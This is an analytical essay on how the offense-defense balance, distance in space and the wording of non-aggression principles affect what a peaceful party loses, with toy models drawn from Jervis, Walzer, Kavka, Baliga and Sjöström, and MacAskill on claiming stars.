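Tabarrok's reason for stability could also fail between very different opponents. Human states share most of their weaknesses, but an AI that did not depend on air could poison the atmosphere without inventing a defense for itself. The same would be true of any two civilizations with different physical needs.

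The response adds that the worst wars have become deadlier. No conflict before 1600 killed more than 100 people per 100,000, but several per century have done so since. A commenter suggested another explanation, that wars now involve more of the planet at once. The English Civil War killed about 4.5% of the population, by the commenter's figure, yet it barely affected the global death rate. If the commenter is right, the trend shows that wars have become larger and more connected, but it is weak evidence of how destructive they are for the countries that fight them.

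### What happens when both sides spend more

Even for one pair of rivals with one kind of weapon, g can change as both sides get richer. Blagden cites Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe for the idea that the balance may differ with the scale of a conflict. In the simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks that exploit software flaws in their paper *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), joint increases in investment by attacker and defender favor attack at first and defense later.

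A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a program has ten security flaws. The attacker and the defender search for them independently, and each has the same chance p of finding any given flaw. The defender repairs every flaw it finds, and the attacker gets in if it finds at least one that the defender missed. Its chance of success is

1 − (1 − p(1 − p))^10.

| Share of flaws each side finds (p) | Attacker's chance of getting in |
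|---|---|
| 1% | 9.5% |
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 9.5% |

At first, neither side finds much. As both search harder, the attacker benefits more, because it needs only one flaw while the defender has to find all of them. Eventually the defender has repaired nearly everything and the attacker's discoveries are useless. Reaching that point can take a lot of searching. If each hour uncovers the same fraction of the flaws still hidden, going from 50% of all flaws found to 99% takes more than five times as much searching as it took to reach 50%.

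The example assumes that the program never changes and that users install repairs at once. New code brings new flaws, which could keep the two sides in the middle of the table indefinitely. If both sides use the same tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, and whichever side acts on them faster will win.

A missile shield can behave differently. Suppose the defender has one interceptor for each incoming missile, and each interceptor has a 90% chance of stopping its target. The chance that at least one missile gets through is 10% for a single missile, 65% for ten and 99.5% for fifty. If one hit is enough, matching growth on both sides keeps favoring the attacker, so the defender has to grow faster to keep up. For example, with two interceptors for each of fifty missiles, the chance of a hit falls to about 40%.

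Whether defense catches up therefore depends partly on whether the defender can eventually cover every weak point. A program has a limited number of flaws, and a border has a limited length. Millidge's war involves both a limited problem and an open-ended one. Surrounding a habitat closely with sensors and lasers takes about half a million stations, and a defender that can build them all has closed the gaps. But an attacker can keep adding projectiles and decoys to a synchronized wave, as it can with missiles.

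Growth could also take A and B through a dangerous period before they reach a safe one. While A is poor, it might be unable to reach B, and once B is very rich, it might have covered every approach. In between, A could have the means to attack before B has the means to stop it. Strong defenses later would not protect B during this period.

### Rivals that share a galaxy

Distance is one of the less disputed influences on the balance. Fearon reports that 59 of the 67 wars between states since 1815 were between countries that shared a border or had less than 150 miles of water between them. Neighbors also have more to disagree about, so distance may not explain all of this. In space, distances vary far more than on Earth, and so does the protection they give.

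The table shows how much warning a defender would have of a projectile launched at 90% of the speed of light, if the defender saw the launch. The last two columns apply the earlier laser calculation to a habitat that changes its speed by 1 meter per second. They show how far the habitat could stray and how much energy it would take to vaporize a steel wall one meter thick everywhere the habitat might be.

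| Distance | Warning of a projectile at 0.9c | How far the habitat could be from its expected position | Energy needed, as time at the Sun's full output |
|---|---|---|---|
| One light-hour (within a solar system) | 400 seconds | 7 km | Less than a millionth of a second |
| 4.2 light-years (the nearest star) | 5.6 months | 265,000 km | 35 seconds |
| 100 light-years | 11 years | 6.3 million km | 5.4 hours |
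| 2.5 million light-years (Andromeda) | 278,000 years | 160 billion km | About 390,000 years |

The warning shrinks in proportion to the distance, but the energy needed to burn the whole area shrinks with the square of the distance, so dodging is the first defense to fail as rivals get closer. Between galaxies, a habitat can escape a laser powered by one star with a tiny change of speed. At 4.2 light-years, the same attacker could cover every position the habitat could reach with that change in 35 seconds. If the habitat changed its speed by 1 km per second, the attacker would need a million times as much energy. Collecting that energy from one star would take about a year at 4.2 light-years and about 620 years at 100 light-years. A rival with a thousand stars would need only about seven and a half months at the longer distance.

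Invasion is also much easier between neighboring stars. Ships from Andromeda have to travel at a large fraction of the speed of light to arrive in a reasonable time, but ships from a neighboring star could travel at 0.1c and arrive in 42 years. With exhaust at 0.1c, a rocket traveling at 0.1c needs about 2.7 tonnes at launch for every tonne that arrives, compared with 2.5 million at 0.9c. The defender would have up to 38 years of warning, but the attacker could send reinforcements within a lifetime.

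Defenders keep some of their advantages at short range. Pushing a projectile off course still takes far less energy than launching it, because the ratio of the two energies depends mainly on speed and on how early the defender acts. Defenders near their own industry can also replace their losses more easily than invaders can. But they need stations already in place along every approach, and they may have only months to respond, while defenders of a separate galaxy would have millennia.

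If A and B share a galaxy, the distances that matter are the shortest ones between their settlements. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light-years across, so settlements at opposite edges could get up to 11,000 years of warning. But if A and B have settled alternating stars, many of B's habitats will be within a few light-years of one of A's stars. B cannot then put its sensors and dust clouds between itself and A, because A already lives among B's settlements.

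An argument about two galaxies with one owner each therefore doesn't cover the case where A and B share a galaxy. Even Millidge gives defense only a small advantage between neighboring stars. The commenter's 80% estimate that defense will dominate in most respects needs separate support at that range. If g is 3 between neighboring stars and 70 between galaxies, B can be safe from attackers in Andromeda and still face a ratio of 3 at home, the ratio at which A grew to more than twice B's size by absorbing poorly defended neighbors.

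## What a non-aggression principle forbids, and how that changes its cost

B's loss depends on the wording of its promise as well as on its neighbors. In the examples so far, B may not conquer or strike first, but it may arm itself, fight back and threaten retaliation. Other principles forbid different acts, and a small change in wording can increase B's loss as much as a large change in the cost ratio g.

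| Version | What it forbids | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| No conquest for gain | Taking others' holdings by force to get richer | Striking first out of fear |
| No first strike | Attacking first, even when the other side seems about to attack | Fighting back and threatening retaliation |
| No threats against innocents | Deterring an attack by threatening to kill civilians | Threatening the attacker's armed forces |
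| No force | Any violence, including armed defense | Walls, distance, persuasion and noncooperation |

### Conquest for gain

Thomas Hobbes wrote that people fight for gain, safety and reputation (quoted in Baliga and Sjöström, *The Hobbesian Trap*, 2011). A ban on conquest for gain rules out fighting from only the first of these motives. B gives up the profits of conquest, which in the small model were zero at g = 10 and 31 percentage points of all wealth at g = 0.5. Hardly anyone defends conquest for profit, so this version of the principle has the widest support. Even philosophers who accept some preventive wars can endorse it.

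A ban on conquest for gain still allows expansion for security, and this exception covers more cases as attack gets easier. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) describes conditions in which states can protect what they have only by expanding. French leaders in 1799 wanted no new conquests, but they believed that only an offensive could protect the republic and its satellites. British officials kept finding new regions they had to guard in order to protect the routes to India. A state that had given up conquest for gain could have expanded for these reasons without breaking its word. It would therefore lose less than B does when attack is easy, but its neighbors would still have good reason to fear it.

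### Striking first

In *Just and Unjust Wars*, the political philosopher Michael Walzer rejects preventive war, which a state fights against a danger that may never arrive. Such a war kills soldiers who may have been threatening nobody. But Walzer allows a state to strike first, even before an attack is imminent, if an enemy clearly intends harm and is actively preparing to do it, and if waiting would greatly increase the risk.

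Walzer's main example is the Six Day War. In May 1967 Egypt massed troops in the Sinai, expelled the United Nations force there and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships, which Israel had said it would treat as a cause for war. President Nasser then announced that if war came, Egypt's goal would be to destroy Israel. Israel attacked on June 5. Walzer thinks Egypt probably did not intend to start the war, yet he considers the Israeli strike legitimate. Egypt could keep its regular army on the border indefinitely, while Israel depended on reservists who could not stay in uniform for long.

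Some lawyers cite the Six-Day War as evidence that states accept a broad right of early self-defense. Opinio Juris' *Does the Six Day War Support “Elongated” Imminence?* (2013) objects that Israel did not claim to be acting in anticipation of an attack. This weakens the war as a legal precedent but not Walzer's moral argument, which rests on the danger Israel faced rather than on what its diplomats said.

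A strict ban on first strikes would have required Israel to wait. Some legal critics do consider even preemptive wars illegal. The exception Walzer attributes to Daniel Webster is narrower than Walzer's own and allows little more than a reflex response to an immediate attack.

Waiting is much safer for some states than for others. Jervis compares Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain, as an island, could wait for an aggressor to reveal its intentions before responding. Austria had strong powers on its borders and would already have been in grave danger by then.

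### The price of waiting

Suppose A's first strike destroys a fraction f of B's forces. To match A afterwards, B must have started with

1 / (1 − f)

times as much. That is 1.1 times as much at f = 0.1, twice as much at f = 0.5 and 10 times as much at f = 0.9. Van Evera's example of a surprise attack that reverses 2 to 1 odds corresponds to f = 0.75, so the victim would need four times the attacker's forces just to be equal after the strike.

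Jervis treats the advantage of striking first separately from the cost ratio, but f and g can be combined. If the strike uses up none of A's own forces, A must overcome only the defending forces that survive, and the effective cost ratio falls from g to g(1 − f). The table shows how much of its wealth a holder must then spend to deter attack in the small model, with s = 0.5.

| Cost ratio (g) | No surprise (f = 0) | f = 0.1 | f = 0.5 | f = 0.9 |
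|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 0.7% | 0.8% | 1.4% | 6.7% |
| 3 | 14% | 16% | 25% | 63% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 53% | 67% | 91% |

As with other spending on deterrence, B's twin needs these reserves too. The twin's advantage is that it can strike first. Suppose war is certain, the two sides have equal forces and g is 1. If A and the twin are equally quick, the twin wins half the time. B always absorbs the first blow, and under the contest formula used earlier it survives with probability

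g(1 − f) / (1 + g(1 − f)).

This is 47% at f = 0.1, 33% at f = 0.5 and 9% at f = 0.9, so the ban on first strikes lowers B's figure by 3, 17 and 41 percentage points respectively.

In this example, the ban doesn't put B at a disadvantage while g(1 − f) is above 1, because the side that waits then has the better odds. At g = 3, B can lose up to two thirds of its forces in the first strike before attacking would have been the better choice. At g = 70, it can lose more than 98%. At g = 0.5, waiting is a disadvantage even if the first strike destroys none of B's forces.

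B can lower f by hiding its forces or spreading them out. If A can find 90% of B's missile launchers and destroy 90% of those it finds, f is 0.81 and B needs 5.3 times as many as it would without the threat of surprise. If the launchers move around and A can find only 10% of them, f is 0.09 and B needs only 1.1 times as many. Similarly, a surprise attack that destroys every ship in one harbor destroys half of a fleet split evenly between two harbors, but only 5% of one split evenly among twenty.

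Jervis uses missile submarines as an example of forces that are hard to find. He also points out that a weapon's vulnerability matters most before launch. A bomber that is easy to shoot down in flight but safe at its base gives neither side a reason to strike early.

The number of warheads on each missile can also change f. Suppose two sides have 1,000 missiles each, in protected silos, and destroying a silo takes two warheads. With one warhead per missile, an attacker that fires everything destroys 500 missiles and has none left. With ten warheads per missile, it can destroy all 1,000 by firing 200 and still have 800 left. Striking first has become much more attractive, even though neither side has built more missiles.

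The value of f also affects Walzer's rule, since he allows a first strike only when waiting greatly increases the risk. If B's forces can survive a surprise attack, his rule will usually forbid the same strikes as the strict ban. The two differ most when f is high, which is also when the strict ban costs most. (Waiting can be dangerous for other reasons, as it was for Israel's reservist army.)

### Threatening innocent people

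An agent that relies on retaliation doesn't need to match its attacker's forces. If ten nuclear missiles are enough to deter A, B can lose 90 of its 100 missiles in a first strike and still deter A. Jervis argues that nuclear retaliation can therefore serve the same purpose as a strong defense, even though nothing can stop the missiles. In 1978 he put the cost of deterring a direct attack on the United States at less than 1% of its national product. But this kind of deterrence depends on being able to destroy the attacker's cities.

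The philosopher Jeff McMahan (1985), in *Deterrence and Deontology*, sets out the best-known moral objection to such threats, which he calls the Deontologist's Argument. It has three premises:

1. Using nuclear weapons in the ways that deterrence requires would be wrong, because it would kill civilians intentionally or do more harm than any good it could achieve.
2. It is wrong to intend, even conditionally, to do something that it would be wrong to do.
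3. A credible policy of nuclear deterrence requires a conditional intention to use the weapons.

It follows that nuclear deterrence is wrong even if it always works. The philosopher Anthony Kenny defends a version of this argument. McMahan rejects it, although he thinks there are other strong moral arguments against deterrence. Some writers support the second premise by saying that such intentions corrupt the people who hold them. McMahan replies that this treats the leaders who would order the killing as the victims of the policy. Leaders who were only bluffing might escape the argument, but McMahan sees no reason to believe that American leaders were bluffing.

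In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978), Gregory Kavka argues that the second premise fails in some cases. He imagines a nation that can probably prevent a catastrophic attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate against innocent people. If the attack came, the nation would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate. Suppose the chance of an attack that kills 50 million people is 50% without the threat and 2% with it, and that retaliation would kill another 50 million. The expected number of deaths is 25 million without the threat and 2 million with it. Kavka concludes that it can be right to form the intention and wrong to carry it out. Intentions usually matter because they lead people to act on them, but this one matters because it deters the attack that would trigger retaliation.

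Kavka also argues that a rational and morally good agent couldn't form this intention, because it would see conclusive reasons not to retaliate and can't sincerely plan to act against them. To make the threat real, it would have to corrupt its own values, or hand the decision to vengeful people or an automatic machine. If Kavka is right, a scrupulous B might be unable to deter A even if B had never promised to avoid such threats, because A wouldn't believe them if it knew B well. But Kavka expects bluffing to work in most cases, so this problem may be rare.

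Walzer reluctantly accepts nuclear deterrence despite his concern for civilians. *In Defense of Realism*, by the political scientist David Hendrickson, quotes him as writing, "We threaten to do evil in order not to do it".

A ban on threatening innocents puts B at little disadvantage where armed defense works, since B can stop an invader without killing civilians. But where no defense works and only the fear of retaliation prevents an attack, B may lose everything because of the ban, while an equally armed rival willing to threaten innocents would be safe.

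Aiming at military targets instead doesn't fully solve the problem. McMahan accepts that limited strikes on remote bases might not involve intending to kill civilians. But missiles accurate enough for such strikes could also destroy A's missiles in a surprise attack. Jervis therefore counts weapons that can hit only cities as defensive when neither side can protect its population. By trying to spare civilians, B could give A more reason to fear a first strike.

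### Refusing all force

Absolute pacifists give up armed defense whatever the value of g, but they can still try to reduce the surviving prize s. Jervis calls passive resistance the most extreme example of a purely defensive method. A population that refuses to cooperate can frustrate an occupier, but it would have great difficulty crossing a border to hold a sit-in on someone else's land. (He mentions Morocco's march on the Spanish Sahara as something close to an exception.)

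Suppose occupying an unarmed country costs 10% of that country's wealth. If the conqueror can use 50% of the wealth, the occupation is very profitable. If people refuse to work and the usable share falls to 5%, the occupation loses money. This protection depends on the conqueror needing the people's work. An attacker that wants only land or raw materials can remove the population or ignore it, and pacifists then have little protection when attack is easy.

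### Jervis's four worlds

Refusing to attack can also make an agent safer, if its rivals notice. Jervis combines the offense-defense balance with whether a state's weapons reveal its intentions. A fixed gun in a border fort can't be used to invade, while a tank can be used to attack or defend. The table places B, which keeps the ban on first strikes, in each of the four combinations.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
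|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive arms look alike** | Worst for B. Defense is expensive, and B's own arms make its promise hard to believe. | B can defend itself, and can signal restraint by keeping fewer arms than an aggressor would. |
| **Offensive and defensive arms look different** | B can prove that it is peaceful and will see an aggressor arming, but may struggle to pay for its defense. | Best for B. It can protect itself without alarming anyone. |

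Jervis thinks most periods of history come closest to the case in the top right, because fortifications and obstacles usually help defenders but armies can also attack. His example of the top left is Europe before the First World War, as its leaders saw it. They believed attack had a large advantage, and they rushed to mobilize once war seemed likely. The trenches soon showed that defense was much stronger. Jervis argues that if leaders had understood this, Europe would have been in the bottom right during the first decade of the twentieth century. Even though defense was stronger, B would have been in danger in 1914, because neighbors who wrongly believed conquest was easy might have attacked it.

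A peaceful state may still want weapons that look offensive, either to recover lost territory or to honor a commitment to attack anyone who invades an ally. B's promise allows it to retake what an invader has seized, so B would have some of the same reasons to buy tanks. If B gave up its tanks, A would find the promise easier to believe, but A might also expect to keep any territory it seized.

### When reassurance prevents war

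Two sides that both prefer peace can still go to war if each fears that the other will strike first. In Baliga and Sjöström's model (*Causes of War*, 2024), two players each decide whether to attack without knowing how reluctant the other is. The numbers below are only illustrative.

Suppose two sides dispute a resource worth 1 unit, and peace gives each of them half. Each side loses 0.2 units in a war, and striking first raises a side's chance of winning from 50% to 80%. Attacking a peaceful neighbor is then worth 0.6, and being attacked while at peace is worth 0. If both sides attack, neither gains from surprise and each gets 0.3. Each side also has a private penalty for attacking, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.08 and 0.29.

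About 10% of states have a private cost below 0.1 and will attack whatever their neighbor does. The others would prefer peace if they could count on it, but some are so slightly reluctant to attack that a 10% chance of being struck first makes them attack too. This raises the chance that a neighbor will attack to 19%, which leads slightly more reluctant states to attack. The chance rises to 27% and keeps rising until every state attacks. Baliga and Sjöström call this the Hobbesian trap. In their model, the share of committed aggressors that starts the process can be close to zero.

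If A knows that B will never attack first, A gains nothing by preempting B. Only the 10% of rivals that would attack anyway are still dangerous. B can then expect about 0.45, compared with 0.3 or less if both sides attack. In this example, any state that prefers peace gains by convincing its rival that it won't attack, as long as fewer than 60% of possible rivals are committed aggressors. The ban on first strikes here leaves B better off than an otherwise identical state whose rivals still fear it.

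B can make such a promise believable by giving up the means to attack. Baliga and Sjöström consider a version in which only states that mobilize their forces can attack. If committed aggressors are rare enough, some of the most reluctant states choose not to mobilize, and their fearful neighbors leave them alone. These states risk a military disaster if the neighbor turns out to be an aggressor.

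Talks can sometimes help even when they bind nobody. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) studies two players who each decide whether to acquire new weapons. It shows that if committed aggressors are sufficiently rare, talks can reduce the chance of an arms race from certainty to nearly zero, even though aggressors can send friendly messages too. In the 2024 version, states that are afraid but only slightly reluctant to attack send tough messages. Only aggressors and the most reluctant states send friendly ones, so when aggressors are rare enough, two states that exchange friendly messages have good reason to trust each other.

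### When a promise of peace invites pressure

Aggression can have motives other than fear. In Baliga and Sjöström's *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (2019), each side can seize part of a disputed territory and dare the other to respond. Fear drives conflict when war would do little harm and moving first is a large advantage, provided each side minds losing land more than it values gaining the same amount. When war would do great harm, the situation is more like a game of chicken, and a state seizes territory because it expects the other side to back down.

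Suppose A and B each value every part of a territory equally, and a war over it would cost each side 30% of the territory's value. If A moves first, B would have a 40% chance of winning, so fighting would be worth 10% of the territory to B. A can therefore take 90%, because B does no worse by accepting the remaining 10% than by fighting. If war cost each side only 10%, fighting would be worth 30% to B, and A could take no more than 70%.

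A might hold back because B could make its own grab at the same moment, which would lead to war. Suppose A loses 0.3 units in money and reputation by making a grab. If there is a 50% chance that B will also move, A does better to hold back. If B has promised never to move, A gains by going ahead. B then loses most of the territory because of the same promise that kept it safe in the Hobbesian trap.

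During the Berlin crisis, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told an American visitor that the West would have to be the side that crossed a frontier. A rival can use the same tactic against B by occupying disputed land without firing a shot, so that B would have to fire first to get it back. B's promise should therefore state whether it may use force to reverse an occupation. A promise never to start shooting invites such grabs, while one that allows B to expel occupiers gives A less to gain. (Whether claiming land that nobody holds is aggression at all is a separate question.)

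The link between expensive war and the game of chicken rests on the assumption that a state that stays peaceful can always avoid war by conceding. Baliga and Sjöström note that if the danger is instead a surprise attack that leads straight to war, fear could still be the main cause of conflict when war is expensive. Reassurance would then help again.

A promise of peace can also weaken the other side's incentive to sign a treaty. In one version of the 2024 model, a mediator proposes a binding agreement to divide a resource equally. Both sides sign because each expects to be attacked if it refuses. This works partly because neither side is committed to peace whatever happens. If one side were known to have made that commitment, the other could refuse to sign without fearing an attack, and might do so if it wanted more than half.

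### Whether others can rely on the promise

The usual objection to reassurance is that nobody can directly observe B's intentions. Jervis adds that leaders committed to peace can't bind their successors. Values can also change, and a state that is satisfied now may want more later.

A doesn't need to be certain, however. In the Hobbesian trap example, a rival with a private attack cost of 0.15 stays peaceful as long as it thinks the chance that B will attack is below 25%. That threshold rises to 50% for a rival with a cost of 0.2 and falls to 5% for one with a cost of 0.11. How much proof B needs to offer therefore depends on how close its rivals already are to attacking.

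When offensive and defensive arms look different, B's weapons can also give A evidence that B's words can't, because a state that wants to attack usually has to build visibly offensive weapons. Suppose B would need three years to build an invasion force, and A could detect the work and prepare a defense within two. A change of government in B would not leave A exposed, so A's safety depends more on B's current weapons than on its future leaders. When the arms look alike, A gets no such warning and has to rely much more on B's promise. B therefore finds it hardest to reassure A in Jervis's worst world, where it most needs to.

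Defensive weapons don't always prove peaceful intentions, because an aggressor can use them to protect one border while it attacks across another. In 1936 the German foreign minister predicted that the countries of Central Europe would change their policies once new forts stopped France from entering Germany. Jervis thinks a state with only forts, fixed guns and a small army would not be much of a threat. A state can therefore offer good evidence of peaceful intentions by going without the mobile forces that an attack would require.

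The naval agreements of the 1920s also made it harder for Japan and the United States to attack each other's home territory. Japan accepted a fleet three fifths the size of the American one, and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands, so neither had to take the other's intentions on trust. The arrangement did not last. By 1941 Japan was trying to take Malaya and the Dutch East Indies, and the United States could no longer protect the Philippines without threatening Japan's security.

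The problem of successors is most serious when B is growing faster than A. Baliga and Sjöström distinguish preemptive war, which a state starts because it fears an immediate attack, from preventive war, which it starts because its rival is becoming too powerful. If A believes B's promise, it has no reason for preemptive war, but the promise does less to stop a preventive one. Suppose B changes its government every five years, and each new government has a 5% chance of abandoning the promise. The promise then has about a 60% chance of lasting 50 years. If B will by then be strong enough to conquer A, A may fight while it can still win, even if it trusts B's present leaders completely.

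## Who gets unclaimed resources before borders settle

If settled galaxies are as hard to conquer as Millidge and Wiblin think, the main contest will be over territory nobody has settled yet. B has promised not to take by force what others hold, but it isn't obvious whether that promise covers uninhabited star systems.

### A starting allocation that lasts

In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill expects owners to trade some star systems and give others away, but he thinks the final distribution would still depend heavily on the starting one. Trade alone might change little, because a seller usually gets something of similar value in return. An owner with 1% of the stars could swap them for better ones but would struggle to acquire half of all stars through trade.

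MacAskill describes several ways to allocate unclaimed resources. Under "finders keepers", the groups with the most power when settlement begins could keep that power indefinitely. An auction would favor whoever was richest at the time. A body that divided the stars according to a principle might choose the wrong one. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, he says the default is reasonably likely to be "seizers keepers", where the first country or company to seize resources keeps them permanently. He thinks this could waste almost all of the future's potential value.

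The race could also be short. MacAskill estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's total output would be enough to send small spacecraft, at very close to the speed of light, to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. Each could carry an AI and tiny robots that would build an industry on arrival. A rough calculation suggests that delivering one kilogram to each of 100 billion stars in the Milky Way at half the speed of light, including fuel for the braking rocket described earlier, would take about 15 minutes of the Sun's output. The sunlight that reaches Earth would take about 60,000 years to supply the same energy. Whoever first collects sunlight on a large scale in space therefore has an enormous advantage in reaching the stars.

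A reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill's summary of the argument, asked whether immortal powers with conflicting values would fight until one destroyed the others. MacAskill's argument can hold even if the owners disagree, but only if conquest stays unprofitable. If g fell to 0.5 between neighboring stars, the starting allocation would matter much less.

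### Outgrowing rivals without a war

MacAskill argues that one country or company could use a temporary lead in technology to seize unowned resources in the solar system. The Sun emits over a billion times as much energy as Earth receives, so the leader could outgrow and dominate everyone else without military action.

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines the economics in more detail. At present, countries that grow at the same rate keep the same relative size. If AI could do all human work, output could buy more labor, which would produce more output, and growth might keep speeding up. A simple formula for this is

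Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is time and k is the same for every country. Larger economies then grow faster. Suppose A starts with 60% of world output and B with 40%, and they neither trade nor copy each other's technology. A's share is 67% when its output has doubled, 86% when it has grown tenfold and 98% when it has grown a hundredfold.

Trade makes this harder for A. If everyone else forms a trading bloc, A needs more than half of world output to outgrow them. The United States has about a quarter, but Forethought estimates that a gain like Britain's in the industrial revolution would raise its share to about 70%. Copying is a bigger obstacle, because followers can adopt inventions that the leader had to develop. To prevent this, the leader would have to stop its companies from making profitable sales abroad. A bloc that outgrew its rivals would also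 set a precedent. If 51 of 100 equal parties outgrew the other 49, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25.

Seizing resources in space could make a country's lead permanent, even without enlarging it. Suppose country A has 90% of world output because its technology is ahead. Once technology reaches its limits, others will catch up and A's share will fall. But if A takes 90% of the solar system's resources before then, it keeps its advantage. A country with 60% of world output might get 60% of those resources or over 90%, depending on how much moving first helps.

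B's promise lets it compete in all these ways, but it can't use force to stop a rival that is winning peacefully. A commenter on a forum copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* thought even a small nation could outgrow everyone else if it had a large head start and nobody attacked it or imposed a very strict embargo. B could join an embargo but not an attack. Suppose A is on course for 90% of all resources, and a strike on its launch sites would have an even chance of holding it to 50%. If we ignore losses from the war, B's twin could expect 30% by striking, while B gets 10%. Keeping its promise lowers B's expected share by 20 percentage points, even though A never attacks anyone.

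### Earth, the Sun and the galaxy

Some writers on space governance divide the contest into three stages. First, one party might gain control of Earth through AI or self-replicating machines. If nobody does, one party might gain control of the Sun's energy by building a Dyson sphere. If that doesn't happen either, rivals will compete for other stars. In one version of this model, about 70% of the long-term outcome depends on the contest on Earth, 30% on the contest for the Sun and almost nothing on the contest for the galaxy.

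A small head start in collecting the Sun's energy could grow into a large lead, because the collectors would power the mining needed to build more of them. In one construction plan, 99% of the material is mined in the last 4 years of a 31-year effort. By one estimate, a rival that started four years late would have to invest 80 times as much to catch up, or $40 billion against the leader's $500 million. A party could also build its collectors closer to the Sun and shade everyone else's. Once it controlled most of the Sun's energy, it could stop others from leaving for the stars.

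Critics object that the contest might be over before anyone builds much in space, because Earth's economy can still grow many times over and accelerating growth could give one party a decisive lead there. A four-year head start is also unlikely if every party with self-replicating machines uses them immediately for fear of falling behind. A secret project would be difficult because most of the technology hasn't been invented yet, and developing it quickly might take a larger effort than the Apollo program. The 70% and 30% are personal judgments, but if the contest on Earth decides most of the outcome, B's views about empty stars matter little. B's loss then depends mainly on the balance between close neighbors, where Millidge's distances give no protection.

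### Two settlers a century apart

Suppose A and B send settlers from the same star at 90% of the speed of light, but B's leave 100 years later. A's settlers then reach every site 100 years before B's, however far away it is.

If A can occupy every site it reaches before B arrives, B gets nothing. A site 50,000 light-years away takes about 56,000 years to reach, so A arrives less than 0.2% sooner and still wins everything. If A can fill only half the sites in its extra century, and the two then split the rest equally, A gets 75% and B gets 25%. In general, if A fills a fraction c before B arrives,

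B's share = (1 − c) / 2.

The head start is the same in both cases, so the result depends on how much A can occupy in 100 years. Machines that double their number every year could grow by a factor of about 10^30, enough to fill any star system if materials allowed. Machines that double every 20 years would grow only 32-fold. The result also depends on the assumption of equal speed. If B's later ships were 1% faster, they would be first to reach everything beyond about 9,100 light-years.

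A also has to hold what it occupies. A new settlement has none of the sensors, lasers and dust clouds that protect an established one. By one rough estimate, it would remain easy to attack for about 20 years, until it could build a basic Dyson sphere. A lead of 100 years, unlike one of five, is long enough to get through this period.

This puts B at a disadvantage even if every border eventually becomes impregnable. Suppose A and B each reach half the sites first, always five years ahead of the other, and a latecomer willing to fight can drive out the first settler half the time. A takes half of B's sites, and B ends up with 25% of the total because it won't attack A's. A version of B willing to fight would have taken as many sites as it lost and kept 50%.

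### Whether settling empty space takes anything from anyone

On one view, settling an empty star system harms nobody, so B can race to claim such systems as hard as A. *John Locke on How Things That Are No One's Property Become Someone's* (2017) predicts that people would accept such claims in practice. If a private company founded a lasting community on Mars, others would almost surely treat it as the owner of its site and the few kilometers around it that it regularly used.

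The philosopher John Locke argued that people come to own unowned things by mixing their labor with them, as when someone fells a tree in a common forest and makes a birdhouse from it. Smith (2015), in *John Locke*, quotes his best-known condition on such claims, that there must be "enough, and as good left in common with others." Locke also held that nobody may claim so many natural resources that some of them spoil. Both conditions would limit a race for the stars. A settler that claimed every reachable star would leave nothing for others, whereas one settlement on Mars would leave plenty. Starlight that an owner never collects might also count as spoiled.

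Locke's proviso, the condition that anyone claiming a resource leave enough for others, is hard to apply to a finite supply. The Prindle Institute explains it as requiring that anyone who comes later be able to use the commons in the same way. If latecomers could keep arriving forever, almost any permanent claim to a star would eventually break that rule. Varden (2012), in *The Lockean ‘Enough-and-as-Good’ Proviso*, treats the proviso as a way to specify each employable person's fair share, but argues that Locke's followers have not yet shown how to apply it without undermining one of their own guiding intuitions. The size of a fair share also depends on who counts. If the Milky Way has 100 billion stars, an equal split among the 8 billion people alive today would give each person about 12. If the population grew a thousandfold, 80 people would have to share each star.

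Philosophers also disagree about whether Locke's theory suits space at all. In *Who owns the moon*, by Rebecca Lowe and Tony Milligan, Lowe proposes that people could earn exclusive use of plots on the Moon if this served certain moral aims. Milligan replies that the solar system is too different from Earth for a seventeenth-century framework to apply and would need a new type of economy.

The other view is that space already belongs to everyone, so a settler that takes too much is taking from others. The main legal support for this is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which says that no nation may appropriate outer space, including the Moon and other celestial bodies, by any means. Capurso (2018) points out that this rule has no official interpretation and that lawyers have argued about it for decades. He traces the idea to Roman law's category of things common to all.

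According to Reason's *Space Is an Opportunity To Rethink Property Rights*, some people argue that the ban on claiming territory in space applies only to states and leaves individuals free to claim it, but almost everyone rejects this. A more convincing argument is that the ban covers celestial bodies but not the resources extracted from them. The Space Review notes that the United States, Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan all have national laws that address space mining. The distinction between territory and resources works reasonably well for a mine on the Moon but would mean little for a star. A settler that collected all of a star's light could say it never claimed the star, yet nobody else could use it.

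Political support for treating space as a shared resource is also weakening. Common Wealth's *Star Wars* (2025) defends space as one of humanity's few remaining commons and warns that corporate lobbying is eroding this status. *Is space a Global Common?* (Martinez and Johnson, 2026) finds that international acceptance of the idea is declining, making it less useful for developing global rules. A would therefore be unlikely to hold back from claiming stars just because B considers them common property.

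### What each reading costs

Suppose A and B are equally capable and are the only parties able to settle 100 star systems now, while eight others will be able to travel later. If B thinks nobody owns the empty systems, it races A and they each get 50. If B thinks all ten parties have equal claims, it stops at 10 and A takes the other 90.

The table gives B's loss compared with its twin's 50%. At g = 70, conquest is unprofitable and everyone keeps what they settled. For the lower ratios, the table uses the contest formula from Bressler and colleagues' model and assumes that A attacks, each side's forces are proportional to its holdings, and the winner takes everything.

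| Cost ratio (g) | B refuses only conquest | B also leaves others their shares | Extra loss from leaving shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 0 points | 40 points | 40 points |
| 0.5 | 17 points | 45 points | 28 points |
| 0.1 | 41 points | 49 points | 8 points |

B's total loss is still greatest where attack is easiest. But the loss from leaving shares for others is greatest where defense is strongest, because nobody can change the division later. At g = 0.1, B would probably lose its extra star systems anyway, so it gives up little by not claiming them. The argument that B loses little through restraint when defense is strong therefore works only if B may claim as much empty space as it can reach.

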